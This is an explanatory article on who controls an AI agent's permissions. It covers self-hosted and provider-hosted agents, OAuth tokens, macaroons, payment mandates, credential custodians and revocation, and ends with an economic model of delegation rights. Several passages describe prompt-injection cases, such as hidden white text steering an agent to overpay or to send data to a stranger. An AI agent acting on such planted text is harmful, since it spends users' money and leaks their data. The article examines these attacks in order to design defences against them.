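# Self-custody and platform custody of AI agent authority

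## What it means to hold an AI agent's authority

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that operates other software for a person, for example to open web pages, fill in forms, write messages and pay for things. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as systems that pursue complex goals for a user with little direct supervision. Agent authority is the set of actions an agent is able and permitted to take in a person's name, and custody is practical control over that authority. Under self-custody, the user has this control, usually through keys or passwords on the user's own devices. Under platform custody, a company holds the credentials or can withdraw the agent's permissions itself. Shared custody splits control so that no single party can use or restore the authority alone.

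An agent told to book a flight from Berlin to Lisbon for at most 400 euros needs a login at the airline or a booking site, where the traveller's name and past bookings are stored. It also needs a means of payment and a model to read the fares and work out where to click next. OpenAI promotes travel arrangements as a job for Dots, the personal agents it launched in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Meta had launched a rival called Muse three weeks earlier. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) describes Muse as having a separate virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) for each user.

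The login uses a credential, which is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of permission. A service is any website, bank, shop or app the agent acts in. The crudest way to equip the agent is to give it the traveller's own password. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a working draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues compare this to telling a friend your secret code to a night club. The friend gets in, but you can't shut them out later without changing your own code, and nobody can tell which of you came. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation, and reserve the word delegation for a permission that the owner can withdraw separately and that leaves a record of who used it.

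The 400 euros are part of the permission's scope, which limits what the agent may do, how much money it may spend, and for how long. How well such a limit holds depends largely on where it is enforced. South and colleagues discuss almost exactly this errand. A user could paste a card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to keep to a budget, but the budget then holds only as long as the model follows its instructions and nobody tricks it. They would rather send the agent to a booking service that stores the card securely and enforces its own spending limit. Bucci and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that only needs to check a bank balance should have no permission to spend. But they acknowledge that nobody can write the narrowest possible scope beforehand, because a language-model agent works out its steps as it goes, whereas the designer of ordinary software knows in advance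 which permissions the program will need.

A standing grant is a permission that stays valid after a task ends, until someone withdraws it. The more useful a personal agent is meant to be, the more standing grants it needs. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. The dot needs lasting access to the account or the inbox where the bill arrives.

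Unlike most software with a password, agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written to make the agent act against its user. On the flight errand, it might be a line of white text on a white fare page, instructing any agent to pick the most expensive ticket and forward the confirmation to a stranger. The agent reads the fares and the planted line through the same channel, and may act on both.

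A version of this weakness is much older than language models. Bucci and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", a program that runs with Bob's permissions but accepts a file name from Alice. Alice is allowed to read the billing log but not change it. She names the log as the program's output file, and the program overwrites it because Bob has permission to write there. She doesn't need Bob's password to do this, just as the author of the white letters doesn't need the traveller's. OpenAI's defences against hidden instructions reduce the risk, but the company says "they do not eliminate it" (quoted in Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026).

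### Five powers and the parties that hold them

Custody comes apart into five powers, which need not all sit with the same party:

- To grant is to give the agent a permission it did not have before, such as a login at the airline.
- To use is to have the agent act on that permission, which takes a credential and a working model together.
- To limit is to set a scope that actually holds.
- To revoke is to withdraw a permission before it would have expired.
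- To recover is to restore the authority to its rightful holder after a lost phone, a forgotten password or a closed account.

Setting a limit on an agent does not enforce it, so the power to limit is easy to overestimate. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, warn that where controls are missing or patchy, a system is limited by what it can do rather than by what its user permitted. They also point out that someone may revoke a permission while the agent is acting on it, and the rules then have to settle whether the action goes through. A traveller who revokes the agent's access a second after it pays for a ticket prevents further purchases but still owns that ticket.

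Besides the user, the agent provider (the company that supplies the agent or the model that runs it) can hold some of these powers. So can the service, which decides whom it admits and what it accepts as proof. The maker of the device or operating system often stores the user's passwords and controls what programs on the device may access. Sometimes a password manager also holds some of these powers. *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you* (Hale, 2026) describes a product that signs agents in without showing them the password.

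Four arrangements cover most of what people use or could use for the flight errand.

| Power | Provider-hosted agent (Dots, Muse) | Agent in a browser on the user's machine | Self-hosted agent, hosted model | Self-hosted agent, local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | User, if the provider offers the agent to them and the service admits it | User, by signing in or lending an open session, if the service admits the agent | User, if the service admits the agent | User, if the service admits the agent |
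| Use | Provider, which runs the signed-in session and the model | Split: session on the user's machine, model at the provider | Split: credentials on the user's machine, model at its supplier | User |
| Limit | User chooses, provider enforces; service sets outer limits | User chooses, provider's software enforces; device maker and service set outer limits | User, through the agent's configuration; model supplier, device maker and service set outer limits | User; device maker and service set outer limits |
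| Revoke | User, provider or service | User, provider or service; device maker can block the software | User or service; supplier can stop the model, device maker the software | User or service; device maker can block the software |
| Recover | Provider for the agent, service for the login | Provider for the agent, service for the login, device maker for synced passwords | User for the agent, service for the login, supplier for the model account | User for the agent, service for the login |

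When the provider hosts the agent, the user approves actions often but holds rather little of the agent's authority. A dot runs on the model GPT-6 Astra and has its own computer in the cloud, according to the Japanese edition of OpenAI's launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). Its browser also runs there. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the sign-in process. By default, the software asks the user before it opens a new website. At the login page, a second model checks for signs of phishing, and the user then types the password into a form that the agent's model cannot see. The signed-in session stays on the remote computer for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. The agent asks again before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that US subscribers to ChatGPT Plus now have Wallet, a feature that completes purchases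 inside ChatGPT once the user approves them.

The traveller can refuse permission at several points and can also withdraw it later. According to Xcelcor, clearing a site's cookies signs the dot out of that site, pausing or deleting the dot stops the agent, and a separate button disconnects 1Password. OpenAI says an open session lasts until it expires or the user clears its data, so a traveller who only disconnects 1Password presumably leaves the dot signed in at the airline.

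OpenAI also enforces the limits that a user sets. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT's app permission settings govern how ChatGPT uses a connected account and do not change the access that the account's provider allows. If a user connects ChatGPT to a mailbox with permission to send, then forbids sending in ChatGPT's settings, the mail service would still accept a message from ChatGPT. The prohibition works because OpenAI's software applies it. Limits on Muse depend on Meta in a similar way. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that a separate agent called Sentinel checks that Muse does nothing online without approval. Meta supplies Sentinel, Muse and the underlying model.

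When an agent works in a browser on the user's own machine, the session stays on that machine but the model remains with the provider. The ChatGPT desktop app has such a browser, and Perplexity's Comet is another. OpenAI describes tools in its desktop browser that work on the page the user has open, through the user's signed-in session. The user has more control because they can watch the agent and interrupt it, but the website may have no way to tell the user's clicks from the agent's. OpenAI's cloud browser does better here because it attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests, according to *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. A website operator can use the signature to recognise the agent and decide whether to let it in.

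### Why self-custody comes in degrees

A self-hosted agent's software and credentials are stored on a machine the user controls. People can build one with OpenClaw. *Your agent, whose interests?* (Azhar, 2026) compares Muse with Azhar's own OpenClaw agent, which he calls his AI chief of staff. With a self-hosted agent, the user mostly has self-custody over granting and revoking authority. No agent provider holds the agent's session with the airline, so none can sign it out.

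But if the agent calls a hosted model, it has to send the supplier a request at every step, such as sending the fare page and asking what to do next. The supplier can refuse these requests by closing the account, ending service in the user's country, retiring the model or judging that the task breaks its rules. The agent then stops, even though the airline login and the card still work. The user keeps four of the powers in some form but loses the fifth, the power to use, to a company that never handled the user's credentials.

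How much this matters depends on how quickly the user can change suppliers. A user who can switch the same agent to another company's model in ten minutes is only inconvenienced, but one whose agent depends on a particular model's behavior, with instructions tuned to it over months, is closer to the position of a Dots subscriber.

Running the model locally removes that dependence, since no supplier can switch off a copy already on the user's disk. But it also removes the company that might have noticed the white letters on the fare page, and it leaves the user's backups as the only way to restore the agent. The airline can still close the account or turn away automated visitors. So even the arrangement in the last column of the table gives the user custody of the agent, though not of everything the agent can do inside someone else's service. A person who asks whether an agent is "self-custodied"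 will usually need to ask about each power separately.

### Liability, abuse and the slow loss of control

Choosing an arrangement means settling three questions, whether or not the user thinks about them.

Holding an agent's authority can affect who pays when something goes wrong. If an agent with a 400-euro limit buys a ticket for 900 euros, the loss could fall on the traveller, the airline, the card issuer or the agent provider. Bucci and colleagues argue that software which may exist for only seconds can never be the responsible party, and they look instead to whoever set the task or supplied the agent, its model or its tools. Custody matters because the party that could have enforced the limit is an obvious candidate to pay.

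Custody also affects who can stop abuse, whether an outsider has hijacked the agent or the user has directed it against other people. A provider that runs many agents can see an attack on one of them and block it for all. The same power lets it cut off a user who did nothing wrong. When a user hosts the agent and runs the model locally, stopping a malicious user falls largely to the service the agent visits, which may not know that an agent is present. This is why South and colleagues want agents to carry credentials that let a service verify that the visitor is an AI agent, whom it acts for and what that person has permitted.

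A user's control over an agent can shrink without the user deciding to give it up. Bucci and colleagues call one way this happens "authority creep". In their illustration, which has no data behind it, a cautious user starts the agent with few permissions. The agent asks for more, and its requests are nearly always reasonable, so the user begins to click OK without reading. Eventually the user grants a broad permission just to stop the interruptions, and the story ends with an empty bank account.

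Product settings can lead to the same result. OpenAI lets users replace "Always ask" with "Always allow" for every website, though it recommends against that. Defaults can have this effect without a click. Dots became available in eligible company workspaces from 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opted out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. A dot also accumulates memories, and an agent is harder to leave when it knows its user well. Xcelcor found in OpenAI's help pages that users cannot currently view or delete these memories one by one.

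Dots and Muse are about three months old, too new to have a long record of losses, but older systems that had to divide the same powers have records going back years. Cryptocurrency comes nearest to pure self-custody, because whoever has the private key can spend the coins and no bank can reverse the payment. Many owners leave their keys with an exchange instead, so the losses of both groups can be compared. App stores are an example of platform control, since a company screens software written by strangers and can withdraw it after people have installed it. An agent provider might do much the same with agents and their plugins. Account recovery is the precedent for the last row of the table. When someone without a password asks for access, the service has to judge whether that person is the owner. Checks that are too strict cause lockout, in which the rightful owner loses access, and checks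 that are too lax allow takeover, in which someone else gains it. All these cases are only loosely comparable to agents, mainly because of prompt injection. A coin thief has to get the key or trick its owner into signing, but an attacker can mislead an agent without taking the key or involving the owner.

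## What the permission protocols allow by design

A service has to tell permitted requests from forged ones. The protocols that do this also determine who can narrow a permission, who can withdraw it, and how quickly. Most of them are older than AI agents. Agent developers have mostly reused OAuth, the protocol people use when they connect an app to their calendar.

### An OAuth grant from consent to revocation

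OAuth lets an app act in someone's account without learning the password. Version 2.0 dates from 2012, and its successor, 2.1, was still a draft in October 2026. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) specifies that the app obtains an access token, which has its own scope and lifetime, and uses it instead of the owner's password.

Suppose the airline from the Lisbon errand supports OAuth. The agent's software sends the traveller's browser to the airline's consent page with a list of the scopes it wants, such as "read bookings" and "make bookings". The traveller signs in there, where the agent can't see the login, and approves the list. The airline's authorization server, the part of its system that issues permissions, then sends the agent's software a one-time code. The software exchanges this code for an access token and usually a refresh token. It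 attaches the access token to every request, and when that token expires, it uses the refresh token to get a new one without asking the traveller again.

The refresh token makes this a standing grant. Access tokens typically last from several hours to a couple of weeks, according to the developer guide *Access Token Lifetime*, while refresh tokens last longer. A companion page, *Refresh Tokens*, explains that servers are designed not to send the app a refresh token's expiration date, because the app could do nothing useful with it. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) proposes disclosing that date, along with the date on which the user's authorization ends. An earlier version of the draft at the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, mentions the worry about "ancient valid credentials" still in circulation. A traveller who connected an agent in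 spring and forgot about it may well have left such a credential active.

The airline writes the list of scopes. The traveller can accept or decline each one, but can't enter "one flight to Lisbon under 400 euros" unless the airline has created a scope for it. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticises OAuth because a scope covers a kind of action, such as starting a bank transfer, without specifying the amount or the recipient. Anyone who obtains the token can therefore do everything the scope covers. Ordinary apps have this problem too. Researchers at the 2024 USENIX Security conference gave the example of Zoom, which needs to edit only the calendar events it created. They built a system in which the app adds this kind of limit to its own token and the service enforces it, and measured a 4.3% increase in latency.

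Picking the narrowest scope from an existing list can be hard because there may not be one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the scopes Google publishes for 517 of its APIs. For each operation, Google lists the scopes that are each enough to permit it, and the developer chooses one. If two of these scopes each allow something the other doesn't, neither is the narrowest.

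An agent may also delegate part of its job to a second agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, standardised a way to do this. The booking agent presents its token to the authorization server and requests a weaker one, perhaps with only "read bookings", for a helper that compares seats. The exchange leaves the original token valid, as the identity-software company Descope points out, so it limits the helper's access but not the booking agent's.

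The new token can name both agents, but only the authorization server writes that record. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a draft that expires on 8 December 2026, recommends but does not require that the delegating agent also sign the record, so that a compromised server couldn't invent a delegation. It does require the scope at each step to be no wider than at the step before.

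*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) standardised how an app revokes a token. The app sends the token back to the server, which invalidates it. Servers must support this for refresh tokens but only "should" for access tokens. If a server doesn't support it for access tokens, the traveller can disconnect the agent and invalidate its refresh token, but the access token keeps working until it expires. The server may also revoke tokens itself in response to a security threat, and apps must handle this.

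Under OAuth, the airline has most of the powers wherever the agent runs. If the traveller moves the agent and its tokens to a laptop at home, an agent provider can no longer withhold the tokens, but the airline still defines the scopes, issues the tokens and can cancel them. Many sites don't offer OAuth for what the agent needs to do. On those sites, the agent works through a signed-in browser session, which usually permits whatever the traveller could do by hand.

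### Tokens whose holder can add limits

A macaroon is a capability token, meaning that whoever possesses it has the permission it grants. Its holder can narrow that permission without asking the issuer. Researchers, most of them at Google, published the design in 2014. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short string. Anyone who has the key and the text can recompute the string, but nobody can work back from the string to the key.

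Say the airline picks a secret key k, computes a first signature s0 and gives the traveller the token. The traveller's software then adds three limits, each time using the last signature as the key for the next:

```
s0 = HMAC(k,  "token 7731: make bookings")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "Berlin to Lisbon only")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "price at most 400 euros")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "until Friday 18:00")
```

The agent receives the four pieces of text and s3, without the earlier signatures. It can add a limit for a helper by computing HMAC(s3, "aisle seats only"). To drop the Friday deadline, it would need s2, which it can't derive from s3. Changing 400 to 900 also fails, because the airline uses k to recompute the chain from the text it receives, and the altered text produces a different final signature.

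Here the traveller writes the limits, rather than choosing from the airline's list as with OAuth, and the airline enforces them. This is about as close as a user gets to holding the power to limit an agent inside someone else's service. The airline's software must be able to check each limit. Comparing one fare with 400 is easy, but a cap on total spending requires the airline to keep a running total. The traveller must also add the limits before the agent sees the token, because an agent that has seen s0 can start again from s0 and leave the limits out. If the provider's software adds the limits, the traveller must again trust the provider.

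Somebody also has to choose good limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several systems that use a model to match scopes to the task. One of them, CAPMAS, writes the resulting scope into macaroons. The macaroons' signatures guarantee that no later step widens the scope, but they don't verify that the model picked the right one.

### Signed mandates for a payment

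A stored card number lets the agent attempt any payment the card allows. A payment mandate is narrower. It is a statement, signed with the user's key, of what the user agreed to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is built on such mandates.

The protocol handles a purchase differently depending on whether the user is present. If a traveller buying a flight is present, the airline draws up a cart with the flight and its price, say 389 euros, and signs it. The traveller then signs the same cart on a phone. Changing the price or the passenger's name after that invalidates the signatures. The card network and the bank learn from a separate mandate that an agent took part. If the traveller will be away, they sign an intent beforehand, such as Berlin to Lisbon by Friday for at most 400 euros, and the agent chooses a flight later.

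An intent leaves the agent room to choose, and a planted instruction can use that room. White text on the fare page could steer the agent to the worst ticket at 399 euros, and the purchase would still match what the traveller signed. A signed cart closes this gap if the traveller actually reads it. (What the signature proves in a dispute is a matter for the courts.)

Signatures alone don't enforce a budget either. Suppose two copies of an agent share 400 euros. Each checks the balance, sees 400 and buys a ticket for 300, so together they spend 600. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, describes a system that prevents this by reserving the money before it authorises the payment. The system then issues a credential that works once, for one exact transaction. It ties the credential to a digest, a short fingerprint computed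 from the payer, payee, amount, currency and other details. The payment system uses up the credential when it pays.

### Custodians that keep the credential

OAuth tokens and macaroons both give the agent a credential it can reuse. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls this "authorization by exposure". In its example, a coding agent holds a token for GitHub, a code-hosting site. An instruction planted in a project's documentation can make the agent publish private code, and an attacker who extracts the token can return later without the agent. The paper also cites an audit of 17,022 agent skills (reusable packages of instructions and code), which found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of them, about 3%.

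Their remedy is a custodian, a separate program that holds the credential and performs only the operation that the user approved. For the flight it would go like this:

1. The agent proposes an exact operation, o: pay this airline 389 euros for this booking, once, within the next few minutes.
2. The custodian adds a random number, r, that is good for one use, and sends both to the traveller's device.
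3. The device displays the operation. If the traveller approves, a security chip signs a hash (a digital fingerprint) of r and o together. The same approval produces a key that opens the custodian's encrypted store.
4. The custodian recomputes the hash from the operation it received, checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used r before.
5. It unlocks the credential, makes the payment and returns the result to the agent.

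If someone swaps the operation for another between steps 3 and 5, the hashes differ and the custodian refuses.

This is shared custody in a fairly strict sense. Between operations, the custodian has the encrypted credential but no key to open it, and the traveller's device can produce the key but doesn't have the store. The protocol is the same whether the custodian is a program on the traveller's laptop, part of the operating system or a company's server. The traveller can enrol a second device to unlock the store if the first is lost, which is simpler than recovery through guardians.

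The sharing weakens when the traveller approves a standing grant, which SUDP allows for low-risk repeated jobs such as reading an inbox. The custodian keeps the approval on file, and the approval contains the key to the store, so the custodian apparently doesn't need the traveller's device again until the grant expires. If a company runs the custodian, a user who turns most approvals into standing grants to save time has moved a long way towards platform custody.

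Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and prove six of them under standard cryptographic assumptions. The other property, protecting the secret from someone who can read the custodian's memory while it works, requires special hardware. They report less than a millisecond of added computing time per call, not counting the time a person needs to read and approve. They also score ten alternatives on the same properties, and none does as well. However, they chose the properties themselves, and they acknowledge that many of the alternatives address related but different problems. In their scoring, South and colleagues' delegation credentials leave reusable authority with the agent.

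*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) has users approve kinds of operation, because approving every operation would wear most people out. It also sits between the agent and the services and holds the user's credentials without sharing them with the agent. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers it, counting a permission as broader if it unlocks more tools. It prompts the user for any missing permissions, then mechanically checks each call against what the user has granted.

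Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. Given the same job, commercial language models found the smallest set of permissions 70–83% of the time and open-source ones 20–34%. MiniScope slowed the agent by at most 7%. It also identified six connectors in real use that had more permission than they needed. Which set is smallest depends on how one counts, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its optimum is unique.

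Because MiniScope takes the coarser approach, it doesn't prevent misuse inside a granted scope. Once the traveller allows the agent to send email, a planted instruction can make it send the itinerary to a stranger. The MiniScope paper acknowledges this limitation and presents it as a tradeoff for fewer interruptions.

*Beyond OAuth* proposes an intermediate approach, PAuth, which uses the user's own wording to derive permission for the particular actions a task implies. On the paper's benchmark, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects that such wording can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for wider permission than the user meant to give.

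### Withdrawing one delegation among several

When agents hire other agents, it isn't obvious what a revocation should remove. Suppose the traveller's booking agent and expenses agent both use the same receipt reader. If the traveller withdraws the booking agent's permission to use the receipt reader, it should presumably keep working for the expenses agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat the agents as points in a graph and each delegation as an arrow between two of them. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from the user. Revoking an arrow e should therefore remove exactly the agents that were reachable before and are unreachable without e:

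```
removed(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
```

In the example, the removed set is empty. A simpler system that cuts off everything downstream of the arrow would disable both the receipt reader and the converter. The opposite error occurs when a chain crosses company boundaries. If the booking agent's provider can revoke authority only inside its own systems and the converter runs elsewhere, the converter keeps authority it should have lost.

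When the traveller withdraws both delegations at once, the system has to evaluate the two withdrawals together. Either one alone would leave the receipt reader with access through the other path, so a system that works out the two removals separately and combines the results leaves that access in place even though no path remains.

*VERA* tested whether such graphs occur in practice by running workflows in LangGraph, a toolkit for building multi-agent systems. In 13 of 25 combinations of workflow and input, some agent had more than one parent. Its method kept all 320 shared agents that the simpler cascade would have cut off. The 500 recorded runs are the 25 combinations repeated 20 times each, so they show that the problem occurs but not how common it is among people's own agents.

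The rule would also surprise some users. A traveller who presses "disconnect" may believe that the receipt reader can no longer access the inbox, when it still can through the expenses agent. This is the correct outcome under *VERA*'s definition.

Correctly revoking an agent's permission may not stop work already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has made a reservation and put a message in a queue. The user then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the program exit. Another machine can still take the message from the queue and turn the reservation into a purchase, because nothing at that stage checks the token.

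In Zhu and Wang's tests, an agent's late actions still went through when the user had only cancelled the task, and when the system had withdrawn the authority only at its source. They stopped when the service receiving them had its own barrier. Zhu and Wang's protocol reports whether a withdrawn authority is fully spent, still live or "indeterminate". If a service won't disclose its pending work, the protocol can only report "indeterminate", so even a user who holds every key depends on the service to know that an agent has stopped.

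### The price of quick revocation

All these designs face the same trade-off. If a service can verify a credential without asking anyone, the credential cannot be withdrawn at once. If the airline checks only the token and the clock, it will keep accepting an otherwise valid token after revocation until the token expires, because revocation changes neither the token nor the time. To stop sooner, the airline has to learn from an outside source that the token has been revoked.

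Lodderstedt and colleagues explained in 2013 that an OAuth token can either contain all the information the service needs or be a reference that the service looks up with the authorization server each time. Only the lookup allows immediate revocation without an additional mechanism. As a compromise, they suggest short-lived access tokens that the app renews with the refresh token.

For example, a traveller's agent is allowed to spend 200 euros an hour. A thief copies its one-hour access token just after the server issues it and spends at the full rate. The traveller notices after 10 minutes and revokes everything. If the shop checks every purchase against a live record, the loss is 200 × 10/60, or about 33 euros. If the shop trusts the token until it expires, the thief can spend up to 200 euros over the full hour. The loss also depends on whether the thief has the refresh token, which would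 let them renew access until the traveller revokes it.

| What the shop checks | What the thief has | Longest misuse | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live record at every purchase | Access and refresh tokens | 10 minutes | €33 |
| One-hour token, no live check | Access token | 60 minutes | €200 |
| One-hour token, no live check | Access and refresh tokens | 70 minutes | €233 |
| Five-minute token, no live check | Access token | 5 minutes | €17 |
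| Five-minute token, no live check | Access and refresh tokens | 15 minutes | €50 |

The five-minute token protects the traveller better than live checking if the thief has only that token, because it expires before the traveller notices anything. A thief who also has the refresh token can renew access just before the 10 minutes are up and get five more minutes.

These figures assume steady spending. If the shop enforces the limit as an hourly allowance, the thief can spend all 200 euros in the first minute, and then no method of revocation helps. A limit of 3.33 euros a minute would fix that but make it impossible to buy a flight. For large, rare purchases, naming the payee in the scope or requiring approval for each payment probably helps more than fast revocation.

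Making a stolen token useless also limits the loss. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the internet company Cloudflare, would tie each token to a key held by the software around the agent, so that a thief with only the token can't use it. The existing standard for this, DPoP, requires a fresh proof with each request that the sender holds the key. The proof covers the web address and the type of request but not the request's contents, which would often include the amount and recipient of a payment. The software around the agent therefore has to ensure that the request it sends is the one it approved.

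Live checking reduces losses, but whoever checks whether a token is still valid learns when the agent acts and at which service, and can reject the token. If the agent provider runs the check, it can stop the agent at any moment, even if the keys are on the user's laptop. A live check run by a company therefore brings back part of platform custody.

A user could run the check instead. Macaroons allow this because a limit can require fresh approval from a named third party, which could be the traveller's phone. The agent then stops whenever the phone's battery dies, unless the airline accepts the token anyway. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci writes that most systems continue when they can't complete a check, and argues that they should refuse by default, with exceptions for emergencies. Refusing is safer against theft, but a traveller trying to rebook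 a cancelled flight with no signal might prefer that the airline accept the token.

A public list of revoked credentials avoids handing the decision to one company. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with self-held keys, delegations that expire at a set time, and a registry, generally a blockchain, that can also record revocations. If the airline downloads the whole list, nobody else learns which traveller's agent it is dealing with. But the airline's copy is only as current as its last download. In the example above, an airline that downloads the list every five minutes could accept a stolen token for 15 minutes, for a loss of 50 euros, the same as with five-minute tokens.

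The sensible compromise is to check based on risk. Blackburn and colleagues let low-risk transactions rely on a recent saved status and require a live query for high-risk ones. For the flight errand, reading fares would need no live check and paying would need one, so the checker would see the purchase but not the search. Some delay remains even then. Bucci points out that a revocation and a request can always be in transit at the same time, and the request goes through if it reaches the service first.

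### A misled agent with the right key

The programmer Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in 1988. It arises when one party chooses what to act on and a program acts on it with another party's authority, as when Alice got a program with Bob's permissions to overwrite the billing log. Capability tokens were the classic remedy. If Alice has to supply a permission along with the file name, the program uses her permission instead of Bob's, and the attempt fails because she never had the right to change the log.

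Under the same rule, an agent would carry out each instruction with the authority of whoever wrote it. Whoever wrote the white text on the fare page has no right to spend the traveller's money, so the text would have no effect. But the model processes the traveller's instructions and the fare page together, so its payment request doesn't show which sentence prompted it. Bucci uses the term "confused deputy 2.0" for this kind of attack, which redirects an agent without breaking any access rule.

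Suppose the traveller runs the agent at home and keeps the payment key on the same laptop. The fare page contains hidden instructions to pay a "booking fee" of 180 euros to some other account. When the agent requests a signature, the laptop signs the payment with the traveller's key, so the signature is valid even though the attacker never has access to the key. The payment also passes a live revocation check, because nobody has revoked anything, and falls within a limit of 400 euros.

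Holding one's own key protects against a provider that leaks it, misuses it or locks the user out. It doesn't protect against this trick, because the key works as intended. The same trick could work on an agent hosted by a company.

A check on the particular payment does help. A macaroon that names the airline as the only payee would make the fee payment fail. Under SUDP, the traveller would see a request to pay 180 euros to a stranger and could decline it, so a hijacked agent could only propose payments. Common developer tools don't provide such a check by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited agent frameworks and found that they let developers decide which tools an agent may call but ship without a check on each individual call.

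Some newer systems track where information comes from. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, which checks the source of sensitive values in a call. Such a rule could require the payee's account number to come from the traveller and never from a web page. This addresses Hardy's problem more directly than a spending limit does, provided that the system correctly labels the source of all information, including text that the agent has summarised or copied.

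Requiring approval for payments doesn't stop an agent from leaking what it reads. An agent with permission to read the traveller's inbox and open web pages can send the inbox's contents to a web page, and each step looks legitimate by itself. Silverlock proposes a "trust ratchet". Before the surrounding software gives the agent protected data, it removes the agent's ways of sending data out, and only a newly authorised task restores them. He concedes that a broad rule will also block harmless work. For example, a travel-booking agent that has just read a passport number in an email needs to send it to the airline.

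These specifications don't show how people and companies will use them. Zhu and colleagues assume that users decide sensibly when MiniScope asks for permission, and SUDP leaves the user's reasons for approving or refusing out of its model. A standard can give a company the power to refuse an agent's requests, but it doesn't determine whether the company uses that power against thieves, competitors or its own customers. The 10 minutes in the theft example were also an assumption about the traveller. A traveller who looks at the account once a week could lose up to 33,600 euros at the same rate, even with a live check on every purchase.

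## Economic models of user control, platform control and certification

An airline that blocks automated visitors can turn away a traveller's agent even if the agent has a valid, narrow and revocable permission. Always allowing airlines to do this gives users and agent companies less reason to invest in agents that book flights, but never allowing it removes a defence against agents that overload airlines' servers or leak other passengers' data. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) formally models this trade-off.

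They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have an automated proxy use the privileges the account already has. The user can revoke it at any time. The agent represents the user without becoming the account holder, and it may do only what the user could do by hand. The right therefore covers only the mode of use, meaning whether a person or a program operates the account. It doesn't entitle anyone to scrape the site, get around its security or demand a new interface.

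The model has three parties: a user, an agent provider and a platform. The platform is the service where the user has an account, such as an airline. The agent provider is separate from the platform and is on the user's side.

### Bargaining after the money is spent

Each party invests before anyone bargains. The user sets up workflows and preferences. The provider adapts its agent to the site and builds in logs and permission checks, and the platform spends on logins, fraud prevention and stability. They can't recover this money, or write a contract beforehand that covers every later dispute. In the baseline, with U, A and P as the investments of the user, the agent provider and the platform, the results are:

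```
value = 10 × U^0.20 × A^0.30 × P^0.25
harm  = 0.15 / (1 + 2A)
```

Each party's investment makes the others' more productive. The provider's investment also reduces expected harm, such as leaked data, fraud and overloaded servers.

The parties then divide the surplus by Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join. For the provider, this works out as follows, where each bracket is the value that group could produce by itself:

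```
provider's share = [ 2 × (all three) + (user + provider)
                     + (provider + platform) − 2 × (user + platform) ] / 6
```

Suppose the Lisbon errand is worth 12 euros when all three cooperate. The traveller and the airline could produce 6 euros without the agent, and the provider and the airline could produce 3 without this traveller. If the airline can veto agents, the traveller and the provider can produce nothing without it. The traveller then gets 4 euros, the provider 2.50 and the airline 5.50. Now suppose the airline may not refuse agents, and the traveller and the provider could produce 3 euros without its cooperation. The traveller then gets 4.50 euros, the provider 3 and the airline 4.50. The agent books the flight in both cases, because the three always reach a deal in this model. The airline never uses its veto, but gets one euro more when it can threaten to.

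The threat also affects what people build. Suppose the provider could spend 2 euros on an improvement that adds 5 euros to the value of full cooperation and 3 euros to what the traveller and the provider can do without the airline. The improvement is worth more than it costs, but if the airline has a veto, the provider recovers only 10/6, or 1.67 euros, and doesn't make it. Without the veto, the provider recovers 13/6, or 2.17 euros, and does. Economists call this problem hold-up: a party that can block a project after others have paid for it can take part of their return, so they invest less to begin with. An app store that can raise its fees after developers have built their apps can take part of their return in a similar way.

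An unconditional right for users reduces hold-up but doesn't make the provider pay for the harm its agent causes. If the provider could spend 2 euros on a safeguard that prevents 5 euros of harm, it would get back only a third of the benefit, again 1.67 euros, whether or not the airline has a veto. The real incentive may be even weaker, because the model subtracts all harm from the sum that the three parties divide, as though they bore all of it. Some harm falls on people outside the bargaining, such as a stranger whose message the agent leaks.

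### Access in return for meeting a standard

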